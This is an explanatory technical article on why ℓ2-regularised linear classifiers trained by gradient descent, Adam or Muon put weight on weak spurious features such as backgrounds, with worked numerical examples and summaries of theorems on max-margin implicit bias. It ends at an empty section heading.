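# Why regularised linear classifiers rely on spurious features and fail out of distribution

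## What are spurious features, and how do they make a linear classifier fail?

A spurious feature is a property of the input that correlates with the right answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. The usual example is the grass behind a cow. A classifier that relies on such features can do very well on new data that resemble its training data, but worse than chance on data that do not. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes this reliance as common across benchmarks and lists image textures, backgrounds, rare words in text and clinical rules of thumb among the features. Most of those cases concern deep neural networks. Linear classifiers can fail in the same way, and they are simple enough that we can write down their weights and see why.

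### Scores, margins and losses

A linear classifier takes a list of numbers that describe an example, its features x = (x₁, …, x_d). It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the products to get a score, w·x, whose sign is the prediction. If the label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, the margin is y(w·x). A correct prediction has a positive margin, which is larger the further the score is from zero.

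Suppose a linear classifier separates pictures of cows (y = +1) from pictures of camels (y = −1) using two features. The first is the animal's shape, +1 if cow-like and −1 if camel-like. The second is the background, +1 for grass and −1 for sand. If the weights are 1 for shape and 2 for background, a cow on grass scores 1 + 2 = 3. The same cow on sand scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the classifier labels it a camel.

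| Picture | Features (shape, background) | Score | Margin | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | (+1, +1) | 3 | 3 | 0.049 |
| Camel on sand | (−1, −1) | −3 | 3 | 0.049 |
| Cow on sand | (+1, −1) | −1 | −1 | 1.313 |
| Camel on grass | (−1, +1) | 1 | −1 | 1.313 |

The last column gives the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)) for a margin m. The loss is close to zero for a large positive margin and grows roughly in proportion to the size of a negative one. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard way to train a classifier, chooses the weights with the lowest average loss over all the training examples. If 90% of the pictures show an animal against its usual background, the average loss here is 0.9 × 0.049 + 0.1 × 1.313, or about 0.175.

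Practitioners often add an ℓ2 penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the penalty's strength. In the example, ‖w‖² is 1 + 4 = 5, so at λ = 0.01 the penalty adds 0.025 to the loss. Because the penalty squares the weights, one weight of 2 adds as much to the loss as four weights of 1. Several small weights on features that agree with one another can therefore reach a given score with a smaller penalty than one large weight.

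### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which ran photographs through a commercial image recogniser. The recogniser labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two pictures of cows by the sea, its top five labels did not include "cow", though for one of them they included "mammal".

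The paper's main experiment is better evidence than three photographs. Beery and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise 15 kinds of animal in pictures from automatic cameras at fixed sites in the American Southwest. Its error was 19% on new pictures from the training sites and 41% on pictures from other sites. When they cropped the pictures to the animals, the errors fell to 8% and 20%. Cropping removes most of the scenery, yet the error at new sites was still more than double the error at the training sites, so background alone probably does not explain the gap. Lighting and camera type also vary between sites.

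In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) use a thought experiment about classifying pictures of cows and camels. Most training pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, so a network can reduce its training error by classifying landscapes. They informally call a correlation spurious if one does not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. An invariant feature, which other papers call "core" or "stable", has the same relation to the label in training and test data. In this example, the animal's shape is invariant and the background is spurious.

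The strength of a spurious correlation can differ between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one country where 80% of the cows stand on grass and another where 90% do. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the correlation can even change sign. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, consider the extreme case of a test in which every cow stands in a desert and every camel in a meadow.

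Researchers often measure the damage in two ways. The first is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which is accuracy on data in which the spurious correlations have changed. In-distribution accuracy, by contrast, is measured on new data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The second is worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, group examples by their combination of label and spurious feature, which gives four groups here. The majority groups are cows on grass and camels on sand, because their background agrees with the label, and the minority groups are cows on sand and camels on grass.

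The classifier in the table is right on every majority picture and wrong on every minority one. If 90% of the pictures are from the majority, its in-distribution accuracy is 90%, but its worst-group accuracy is zero. If the proportions reverse, its OOD accuracy is 10%, and in the test with every cow in a desert, it is zero. If the pictures within each group stay the same, OOD accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by the new proportions, so it cannot fall below worst-group accuracy.

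Actual models can come close to this caricature. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that models trained by ERM had a test accuracy of about 50% averaged over the groups, but almost zero on the worst group. This means they were nearly perfect on the two majority groups and failed almost completely on the two minority groups. Training accuracy didn't reveal this failure, because the models had overfitted to the minority examples in the training set and often classified them perfectly. Averaging the loss over all examples is part of the problem because, as *Let Samples Speak* (2025) notes, it gives the larger groups more influence on the result.

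### Three kinds of "uninformative" feature

The term "uninformative", applied to any feature that carries little information about the label, covers three different cases that we need to distinguish to explain why a classifier fails.

Pure noise, such as the last digit of a picture's file name, has no relation to the label in any environment. A weakly correlated but invariant feature helps a little in every environment. For example, only some cows have a patched coat, but it points to a cow wherever the cow is standing. A weakly correlated and spurious feature helps a little in training but can mislead in other environments. For example, an overcast sky might be slightly more common behind cows only because the photographer's pastures were in a rainy country.

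*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) gives definitions that distinguish these. A feature is stable if the probability of each label given the feature is the same in every environment. It is informative in an environment if feature and label are statistically dependent there. Noise is stable if the share of cows stays the same, but it is not informative. The patched coat is both stable and informative, and the overcast sky is informative in training but unstable.

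A feature's stability is also separate from how well it predicts the label. The same paper uses a well-known set of coloured handwritten digits in which the digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour, the spurious feature, does better in training, but its relation to the label changes between environments. The paper argues that discarding such features wastes information, since a classifier that could adjust its use of colour to the test environment would beat one that relies on shape alone. An ordinary linear classifier can't make this adjustment because its weights are fixed.

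The usual measure of a weak spurious feature's strength is γ, the mean of the label times the feature. In the model from *Domain Generalization via Nuclear Norm Regularization* (Shi, Ming and colleagues, 2023), each spurious feature is generated so that, in training, its product with the label is uniform between 0 and 1 with probability ½ + γ and uniform between −1 and 0 otherwise, which makes the mean γ. At test the mean becomes −γ. With γ = 0.05, the feature has the same sign as the label in 55% of training examples and 45% of test examples. At γ = 0 the feature is noise, and its distribution is the same in training and test. At γ = ½ it is indistinguishable from an invariant feature in the training data, because the model gives invariant features that same distribution.

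These weak and unstable features matter most here because a classifier may use hundreds of them at once. Noise also matters when data are finite. A coin-flip feature agrees with the label in about half of 100 training examples, but among 1,000 such features, about 28 will agree in 60 or more by chance. In that sample, they look just like spurious features. On new data, their agreement falls back to about half but does not reverse, as a spurious feature's can. A classifier can also use noise to fit individual awkward examples, such as the few camels on grass, without learning anything about camels.

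### Explicit penalties and implicit bias

An ℓ2 penalty is explicit regularisation. It adds a term to the objective that grows with the size of the weights, and changing λ changes which weights minimise the objective. Implicit bias is the tendency of the training procedure itself to reach one solution among many that fit the data equally well. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. It has an implicit bias even when the objective contains no penalty.

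The distinction matters because some theorems about spurious features concern classifiers trained with an explicit penalty, and others concern gradient descent without one. Shi and colleagues analyse an explicit penalty that must not be too small, and assume unlimited training data. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) analyse gradient descent without a penalty on a finite sample. Sagawa and colleagues connect the two cases: if some linear classifier gets every training example right, the penalised solution as λ shrinks towards zero and the endpoint of unpenalised gradient descent both point in the direction of the maximum-margin classifier. With a sizeable λ, or with training stopped early, a result about one need not hold for the other.

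### When the invariant features suffice, and when they do not

Some failures are easy to explain. If the invariant features predict the label imperfectly, a spurious feature can increase training accuracy, so a procedure that optimises training accuracy should use it.

An example like those in the appendix of Nagarajan and colleagues' paper shows the size of the effect. Let the invariant feature follow a normal distribution with mean y and variance 1, so that its sign matches y 84% of the time. Add a spurious feature with mean y and variance 4, whose sign matches y 69% of the time. The most accurate rule weights each feature by one over its variance and raises training accuracy to 87%. (The paper's appendix divides by the standard deviation, a slip that doesn't affect its argument.) If the spurious feature's mean then flips to −y, accuracy drops to 75%, below the 84% from the invariant feature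 alone. With eight independent spurious features of the same strength, the best rule reaches 96% on data like the training data and 28% after the flip. In both cases the classifier is the most accurate one for the data it was trained on, so the failure doesn't come from a penalty or a quirk of the training procedure.

That explanation fails where the invariant features predict the label perfectly. Puli and colleagues give two standard image benchmarks as examples. One task is to tell blond hair from other hair, with gender as the spurious feature. The other is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with the background of water or land as the spurious feature. The hair or the bird's body is enough to determine the label, so the spurious feature adds no further information, and the best predictor for the training data is also the best for the test data. Models trained in the ordinary way still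 rely on the spurious feature, and can do worse than chance when its correlation with the label changes.

Swapping the weights in the two-feature example, so that shape gets 2 and background gets 1, leaves the penalty unchanged, gives every picture a positive margin, and lowers the average loss from 0.175 to 0.075. Minimising the loss should therefore favour shape over background. Something missing from the example must make the classifier rely on the background, and the scale of the features is one candidate. In the cow and camel problem in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), the animal coordinates determine the label completely but are a hundred times smaller than the background coordinates. Getting the same score from an animal coordinate as from a background coordinate therefore takes a weight a hundred times as large, which makes the squared penalty ten thousand times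 as high.

In the perfect case, many linear classifiers fit the training data without error, so the question is which one training produces and why it would put weight on a feature it doesn't need. For the weak features, the question is how many of them, at what γ, it takes to outweigh r invariant features under an ℓ2 penalty. Both answers may depend on the number of training examples and on λ, and it is not obvious in advance whether a stronger penalty should help or hurt. If sharing weight among all correlated features causes the failure, limiting how many features a classifier may use looks like a natural remedy, provided that it keeps the invariant ones.

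## Which linear classifier does training choose when many fit the data?

A linear classifier with more features than training examples can nearly always fit its training labels perfectly. If no example is a weighted sum of the others, some weight vector w satisfies w·x = y for every example, whatever the labels are. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) notes that such data are therefore linearly separable with high probability, meaning that some w gives every training example a positive margin. Every w close enough to that one does too, so infinitely many classifiers fit the training labels perfectly, and they can put very different weights on the spurious features.

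Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every prediction unchanged, so only the direction of w matters. That direction depends on the penalty and the algorithm.

### From a strong penalty to a weak one

The ℓ2-penalised classifier minimises the average logistic loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖². At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives

λw = E[ yx / (1 + e^m) ],

where m is an example's margin and E is the average over the training examples. The weights are thus a weighted sum of the vectors yx, and an example counts for more the lower its margin is. The factor 1/(1 + e^m) is close to 1 for a badly misclassified example, ½ for one on the boundary, and about e^(−m) for one with a large margin.

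Because that factor never exceeds 1, the length of w is at most E‖x‖/λ. When λ is very large, all the weights are tiny, every margin is close to zero and every factor is close to ½. Therefore

w ≈ E[yx] / (2λ).

If the two classes are equally common, E[yx] is half the difference between the class means, so this is the mean-difference direction. Each weight depends only on the mean of the label times its own feature. For features on a common scale, that mean is proportional to the feature's correlation with the label. In the model of Shi and colleagues, the mean is ½ for an invariant feature and γ for a spurious one, so a spurious feature with γ = 0.05 gets a tenth of the weight of an invariant feature. In this limit, ten copies of one feature would each get the same weight as a single copy.

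How large λ must be for the mean-difference formula to hold depends on the data. If we keep one more term of the factor, making it ½ − m/4, the condition becomes (λI + E[xxᵀ]/4)w ≈ E[yx]/2, where I is the identity matrix. So λ must be much larger than a quarter of the largest eigenvalue of E[xxᵀ]. That eigenvalue is the greatest mean squared score that any w of length 1 can produce, and it can be large when there are many correlated features.

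The cows and camels show what happens as λ falls. The vector yx is (1, 1) for majority pictures, which again make up 90% of the data, and (1, −1) for minority pictures, so E[yx] = (1, 0.8). Let a be the margin on majority pictures (the sum of the two weights) and b the margin on minority pictures (their difference). Adding and subtracting the two components of the condition for the minimum gives one equation for each margin, a(1 + e^a) = 1.8/λ and b(1 + e^b) = 0.2/λ. Solving them numerically gives these weights:

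| λ | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Background ÷ shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.038 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.361 | 0.266 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 1.363 | 0.688 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 2.978 | 0.850 | 0.29 |
| 0.001 | 4.829 | 0.915 | 0.19 |
| 0.000001 | 10.92 | 1.01 | 0.09 |

All six classifiers get every picture right, but they rely on the background to very different degrees. The weight on the background keeps rising towards ½ ln 9 (about 1.10), where the minority pictures' low margins exactly offset their being nine times fewer. The ratio of background weight to shape weight falls only because the shape weight grows without limit.

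The direction of w therefore tends to (1, 0), the maximum-margin classifier for these data. For every picture to have a margin of at least 1, the sum and the difference of the weights must both be at least 1, and the shortest w that satisfies both conditions is (1, 0).

Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, proved that on any separable data set, the classifier's direction approaches the one whose smallest margin is largest as the penalty strength λ tends to zero. The minimum of the penalised objective also tends to zero, which requires the loss to do the same, so the weights must grow without limit. Consider two directions of length 1 whose smallest margins on the n training examples are 0.5 and 0.4. When both are multiplied by a large number t, the total loss is at most about n·e^(−0.5t) for the first and at least about e^(−0.4t) for the second. With 1,000 examples,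 the first has the lower loss once t exceeds ln(1000)/0.1, or about 69. In general, once the weights are large enough, the direction with the larger smallest margin has the lower loss, whatever the margins on the other examples.

This argument needs a loss that falls fast enough. Rosset and colleagues require that, as the weights grow, the ratio of the loss at a slightly smaller margin to the loss at the full margin grows without bound. The logistic and exponential losses meet this condition, but a loss of 1/m does not, because its ratio stays constant. The same theorem covers penalties on other norms, with the margin measured in the matching norm. It does not cover a fixed λ, where the solution can be far from the limit. In the table, the background still has 29% of the weight of the shape at λ = 0.01.

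### Gradient descent without a penalty

Without a penalty, the logistic loss has no minimum on separable data, since doubling the weights of a perfect classifier always lowers it. Gradient descent therefore keeps lengthening the weight vector. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

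where ŵ is the maximum-margin classifier. For almost all data sets the remainder ρ(t) stays within fixed bounds, and in the exceptional cases it grows no faster than log log t. The length of w thus grows without limit while its direction converges to that of ŵ, from any starting point. The theorem assumes separable data, a smooth decreasing loss with an exponential tail (such as the logistic loss) and a constant step size below a limit that depends on the data.

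The reason is again the factor 1/(1 + e^m). Each step adds to w a multiple of the average of yx/(1 + e^m), and once all the margins are large, the factor is about e^(−m). Suppose the direction of w has roughly settled, and one example has a margin of 1 per unit length of w and another has a margin of 2. When w has length 1, the first example has e, or about 2.7, times the influence of the second. When w has length 10, the ratio is about 22,000. Later steps therefore depend almost entirely on the examples nearest the boundary, known as support vectors. As w grows, these steps outweigh the earlier ones, and the direction of w approaches that of a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. A separating classifier of that form is the maximum-margin classifier.

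The logarithm arises for the same reason. If w has length g and the nearest examples have a margin of 1 per unit length of w, each step lengthens w by an amount proportional to e^(−g), so g grows like ln t, where t is the number of steps.

The direction of w(t) therefore converges very slowly. For almost all data sets, its distance from the limit shrinks like 1/log t, so halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t. In the cow example, the weight on the background again approaches ½ ln 9, but its share of the total shrinks only like 1/log t, so stopping training early leaves a larger share on the background.

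Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a neural network on a standard set of small photographs, though their theorem doesn't cover the whole network. Between the 50th and 4,000th passes through the training data, the length of the last layer's weights grew from 13.6 to 27.5. The error on held-out photographs fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The loss can rise while the error falls because longer weights make the remaining wrong predictions more confident. Stopping training when the held-out loss began to rise would therefore produce a different classifier from the one in the theorem.

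Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, connect gradient descent to the penalised solutions. At each step t, they take the classifier with the lowest loss among those whose weight vector is no longer than w(t). Limiting the length in this way is equivalent to adding an ℓ2 penalty of some strength. They show that these classifiers and the gradient descent iterates converge to the same direction. Running gradient descent for longer therefore acts much like lowering λ, although the two aren't identical at every step.

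When no linear classifier can separate the data, the training set splits in a unique way into a separable part, which may be empty, and a remainder on which getting one example right always means getting another wrong. Along the directions that the remainder spans, the weights converge to a finite optimum. Any component outside those directions keeps growing like ln t, and its direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier for the separable part. If the separable part is empty, as is likely with noisy labels and many more examples than features, unpenalised training converges to the ordinary logistic regression fit, which does not depend on margins.

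Later work relaxes some of the original conditions. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves that with the logistic loss, any constant step size leads to the maximum-margin direction, even one so large that the loss goes up and down during training. With the exponential loss, a large step can make training diverge. According to *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, the direction also converges for losses with polynomial tails, but Soudry and colleagues report that it does not converge to the maximum-margin classifier in that case.

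### How the norm divides the weight

In the cow example, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background because the background predicts the wrong label in the minority pictures. Often no training example contradicts a spurious feature so clearly, and the weight on that feature then depends on the choice of norm.

In this example, one training point has the label +1 and the features x = (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The first feature is invariant, and the other four are weaker and spurious. We require w·x = 1 and find the smallest w in each of three norms. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute weights, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute weight. The last column gives the margin if the four weak features change sign in the test data.

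| Norm | Smallest weights | Share of score from first feature | Margin after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1/2 | 0 |
| ℓ∞ | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/3 | −1/3 |

A unit of weight on the invariant feature adds 1 to the score, compared with 0.5 on a weak feature, so minimising the ℓ1 norm puts all the weight on the invariant feature and gives a sparse classifier. The ℓ2 norm penalises large weights disproportionately, and the best weights are proportional to the features, with w = x/‖x‖² and ‖x‖² = 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2. Each weak feature then contributes only 0.125 to the score, but the four together contribute as much as the invariant feature, so reversing them reduces the margin to zero. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest weight, so raising the others to match doesn't increase it, and all five end up equal. The weak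 features then provide two thirds of the score, and the prediction is wrong after the reversal. With only two weak features, the margin after reversal would be zero under the ℓ∞ norm and 1/3 under the ℓ2 norm.

Simple algorithms reach these three solutions without any penalty. With a single training example, the gradient points along −x whatever the current weights are. Gradient descent from zero therefore moves the weights in proportion to x, which gives the ℓ2 solution. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, changes only the first weight and gives the ℓ1 solution. Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every weight by the same amount, which gives the ℓ∞ solution.

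### Adam and sign descent

Most neural networks today are trained with Adam or a close variant rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Weights with small gradients therefore move about as fast as weights with large ones, much as in sign descent.

Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam has the same limit as sign descent. On separable data with the logistic or exponential loss, the smallest margin divided by the ℓ∞ norm of the weights converges to its largest possible value. The proof requires step sizes that shrink to zero but sum to infinity, and Adam's running average of gradients must have a memory no longer than that of its running average of squared gradients. If the step size at step t shrinks like t^(−a), with 0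 < a < 1, the margin converges at a polynomial rate, much faster than the logarithmic rate of gradient descent.

The result also depends on leaving out ε, a small constant (usually 10⁻⁸) that implementations add to Adam's denominator to avoid dividing by zero. As the loss tends to zero, so do the gradients, and ε eventually dominates the denominator. Adam then divides every gradient by nearly the same number, so it behaves like gradient descent, and earlier work proved that it converges to the ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier. Zhang and colleagues argue that the version without ε describes practice better, because people seldom train long enough to reach that stage. Their simulations with ε support this.

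Batch size can also change which classifier training chooses. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) proves that Adam, when it uses one training example per step instead of the whole training set, converges to the ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier on some specially constructed data sets. In general, it converges to a classifier that maximises the margin in a norm that depends on the data. Signum, sign descent with a running average of the gradient, converges to the ℓ∞ maximum-margin classifier for any batch size.

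The best-known experiments suggest that Adam reduces reliance on spurious features, contrary to what the five-feature example implies. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared neural networks trained with Adam to those trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a few examples. Adam had the higher worst-group accuracy on four standard benchmarks, including the waterbird and blond-hair tasks. It also did better on handwritten digits with a coloured patch as the spurious feature when the correlation was reversed in the test data.

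The paper's theory explains this using a small network with one hidden layer and data with two useful features, one that separates the classes with a straight line and another that helps only if the boundary can bend. Gradient descent uses only the first feature, while sign descent uses both and, under some conditions on the data, makes fewer errors. The proofs assume unlimited data and a linear loss instead of the logistic one, so they don't apply directly to the classifiers discussed here.

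The conflict with the five-feature example disappears if we swap the roles of the features, so that the strong feature is spurious and the four weak ones are invariant. If the strong feature then reverses at test, the margins become −1 for the ℓ1 solution, 0 for ℓ2 and +1/3 for ℓ∞. Spreading the weight now helps because it limits reliance on the strong feature. Vasudeva and colleagues chose tasks in which the spurious feature is the easier one to learn, so their results fit this case. We can infer little from those results about a classifier with hundreds of weak spurious features, and the researchers do not claim that Adam's bias is always better.

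### Spectral descent and Muon

Muon, a newer optimiser for large language models, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. In its ideal form, it keeps the directions of the gradient matrix but sets all its non-zero singular values to 1, so it updates strong and weak directions by the same amount. Without momentum (the running average of gradients), this is spectral descent. An ordinary classifier has a single weight vector, whose only singular value is its length, so its spectral norm is the same as its ℓ2 norm. The distinction between these norms matters when the weights form a matrix, as with several classes or matrix-valued inputs.

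For those cases, *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) proves convergence to the maximum margin in the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value. The proof assumes separable data, exact singular values and step sizes that shrink to zero but have an infinite sum. In *From Spectral to Frobenius*, Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) compare the spectral solution with the one that has the smallest Frobenius norm, which is the ℓ2 norm of all the entries. For a single training input with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the spectral solution has 1/3 in both diagonal positions, while the Frobenius solution has 0.4 and 0.2. If the weaker input entry changes sign at test time, the margin is 1/3 for the spectral solution and 0.6 for the Frobenius one, so the spectral solution is more vulnerable to weak spurious directions.

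Real implementations of Muon approximate the singular-value step with a fixed number of polynomial iterations, usually five, and add a small ε when they normalise the gradient. Wu and colleagues prove that this version converges to the Frobenius solution, as gradient descent does. As with Adam, once the gradient is much smaller than ε, normalisation divides the gradient by a constant. The polynomials are nearly linear for small inputs, so the update becomes a gradient descent step plus errors with a finite sum.

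For the logistic loss, that proof requires a step size below 10⁻⁹ when training uses no momentum, the default ε of 10⁻⁷, five iterations and examples of length 1, so it may have little bearing on ordinary training runs. If the number of iterations grows slowly during training, the spectral limit can apply again.

In *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent*, Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi (2026) compared spectral descent with gradient descent on matrix inputs that contain a shared signal and a "shortcut" particular to each example. These shortcuts are noise rather than spurious features, but a classifier can use them to memorise wrong labels. In one simulation with 100 training examples, each label had a 45% chance of being wrong. When all the shortcuts lay along a common direction, spectral descent was almost perfect on new data and gradient descent was close to chance. When the shortcuts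 pointed in many directions, gradient descent did substantially better. Braun and colleagues also prove that a single step of spectral descent can fit all the training labels and predict well on new data, but that training further towards the limiting direction can make its predictions much worse.

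## When do many weak spurious features outweigh the invariant ones under an ℓ2 penalty?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, used an early model of one strong feature competing with many weak ones to explain why accurate classifiers can be vulnerable to adversarial examples. These are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier err. In the model, the attack has the same effect as reversing every weak correlation at once.

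### One strong feature against many weak ones

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.04. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.6% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.04y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.997% of the time.

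The attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.08 here and small compared with a weak feature's standard deviation of 1. Subtracting 2ηy from each weak feature moves its mean from ηy to −ηy, and the average of the weak features then gives the wrong label 99.997% of the time. A change of 0.08 can't flip the sign of the strong feature.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 1 − δ accuracy on ordinary data has at most δp/(1 − p) accuracy under this attack. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary data is right at most 19% of the time when attacked. This holds whatever the penalty, because the strong feature matches the label only 95% of the time, and a classifier can do better only by using the weak features.

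A second theorem concerns the soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier that minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m) for a margin m, plus an ℓ2 penalty. With unlimited training data, η at least 4/√d and p at most 0.975, the classifier's accuracy is above 99% on ordinary data and below 1% under attack.

The first step of the proof is to show that the best classifier gives every weak feature the same weight. The weak features all have the same distribution, so swapping the weights of two of them leaves the loss unchanged. If those weights differed, averaging the original classifier with the swapped one would lower the penalty and, because the loss is convex, would not raise the loss. Since the weights are equal, we can treat the sum of the weak features divided by √d as one pooled feature, with mean 4y and variance 1 when η = 4/√d.

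The proof then sets λ so that the weight vector has length 1. If the pooled feature had a weight below 1/√2, the average hinge loss would be more than 0.016 on the examples where the strong feature is wrong. Those examples are at least 2.5% of the data, so they would add at least 0.0004 to the overall loss. But putting all the weight on the pooled feature gives a loss below 0.0004. The pooled feature therefore gets at least as much weight as the strong one, and because its mean is four standard deviations from zero, it nearly always determines the prediction.

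Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens. It put weight even on pixels that hardly correlated with the label. A classifier trained only on the most strongly correlated pixels resisted attack better than one trained on attacked images. Adding weaker pixels raised its accuracy but made it easier to attack. They note that some of the weight on weak pixels may reflect chance correlations in a finite training set.

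### Perfect invariant features and unlimited data

In that model the weak features improve accuracy on ordinary data. Shi and colleagues remove this reason for using them by making each invariant feature predict the label perfectly. Let z_j be the label times feature j. For each of the r invariant features, z_j is uniform between 0 and 1 in training and test data. For each of the d − r spurious features, z_j has mean γ in training and −γ at test, with the distribution described earlier. The features are independent given the label.

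Each invariant feature has the right sign on every example, so a classifier that used any one of them alone would never make a mistake. The classifier in the theorem instead minimises the ℓ2-penalised logistic loss over the whole training distribution, so there is no sampling noise or chance correlation.

Lemma 1 of the paper describes the weights that result. Every invariant feature has the same weight α and every spurious feature the same weight β, with

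0 < β < α < 1/√r and α/β < 3/(4γ).

At γ = 0.4, the last inequality means that a spurious feature gets more than 53% of the weight of an invariant one. Proposition 3 adds that, under conditions on γ, d and λ, the accuracy on the test distribution is at most exp(−r/10). That is 0.0045% for 100 invariant features. (The proposition also says that a classifier restricted to r or fewer features has perfect test accuracy.)

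### Why the penalised classifier shares its weight

The proof uses the zero-gradient condition from the previous section, which for a single weight reads

λw_j = E[ z_j / (1 + e^m) ].

The swapping argument of Tsipras and colleagues also applies here. Any two invariant features have the same distribution, as do any two spurious ones, so features of the same kind get equal weights and we only need to find α and β.

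β can't be negative, because changing its sign would leave the penalty the same and reduce the average loss. If β were zero, the margin would not depend on the spurious features at all, and the right-hand side of their equation would be γ times the average of 1/(1 + e^m). That is positive, so β must be positive as well. This is why the classifier uses features that it doesn't need: at β = 0, a little weight on any feature that correlates with the label lowers the loss at a rate proportional to γ, while the squared penalty starts out flat.

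α must be larger than β because an invariant feature never points the wrong way. If β were equal to α or larger, moving a little weight from a spurious feature to an invariant one would lower the loss without raising the penalty.

The ratio α/β comes from comparing the equations for one invariant and one spurious feature, which both contain the factor 1/(1 + e^m). If that factor were independent of the two features, the right-hand sides would have the same ratio as the features' means, and α/β would be 1/(2γ). The factor does depend on them, but only slightly when the weights are small, because together the two features can shift the margin by at most 2α in either direction. Using α < 1/√r, Shi and colleagues bound α/β by 1/(2γ − 2/√r). When γ is above 3/√r, this bound is less than 3/(4γ), which is one and a half times the ratio under independence.

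The step from weights to accuracy uses Hoeffding's inequality. It says that a sum of independent variables, each confined to an interval, exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/S), where S is the sum of the squared interval lengths. Divide the test margin by β and replace α/β by its upper bound of 3/(4γ), which can only raise the accuracy because the invariant features always help. The invariant features then contribute 3r/(8γ) on average and the spurious ones −(d − r)γ. To get an example right, the sum must exceed its mean by at least

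t = (d − r)γ − 3r/(8γ).

Each invariant term lies in an interval of length 3/(4γ), and each spurious term lies in one of length 2. If d − r > r/γ², then S < 5(d − r), and the inequality bounds the accuracy by exp(−[4(d − r)γ² − 3r]/10). The same condition makes the expression in square brackets larger than r, so the accuracy is below exp(−r/10).

### The conditions on γ, d and λ

The theorem requires γ to lie between 3/√r and ½. The upper limit keeps spurious features weaker than invariant ones. Shi and colleagues say the lower limit separates spurious features from noise, and in the proof it also keeps the error term 2/√r small relative to 2γ. The lower limit is below the upper one only if r is greater than 36. At the smallest allowed value, r = 37, the bound on test accuracy is about 2.5%.

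The theorem requires d > r + r/γ². Since γ is below ½, the spurious features must outnumber the invariant ones by more than four to one. With r = 100, that means more than 400 spurious features even when γ is close to ½, and about 1,100 when γ is close to its lower limit of 0.3.

The penalty must also be stronger than √r/exp(√r/5) times a constant that the paper does not give. Without the constant, this threshold is 1.35 at r = 100 and 0.002 at r = 2,500, so the condition is much easier to meet with many invariant features.

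Lemma 1 contains no condition on λ, but its proof in the appendix uses one to show that α is below 1/√r. If α were larger, the invariant features would give most training examples a margin of at least about √r/4, so the average of 1/(1 + e^m) would be smaller than a constant times exp(−√r/5). The left-hand side of the zero-gradient equation, λα, would be at least λ/√r, so the two sides couldn't be equal if λ is above the stated order. The same step uses the condition on d to ensure that the spurious features seldom reduce a training margin. The bound on α/β relies on the bound on α, so it needs both conditions too.

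We can avoid the unstated constant by putting numbers into the proof's unsimplified inequality. Any λ above 0.39 is enough at r = 100, and any λ above about 0.0001 at r = 2,500. Even these thresholds are far higher than necessary.

### How many weak features does it take?

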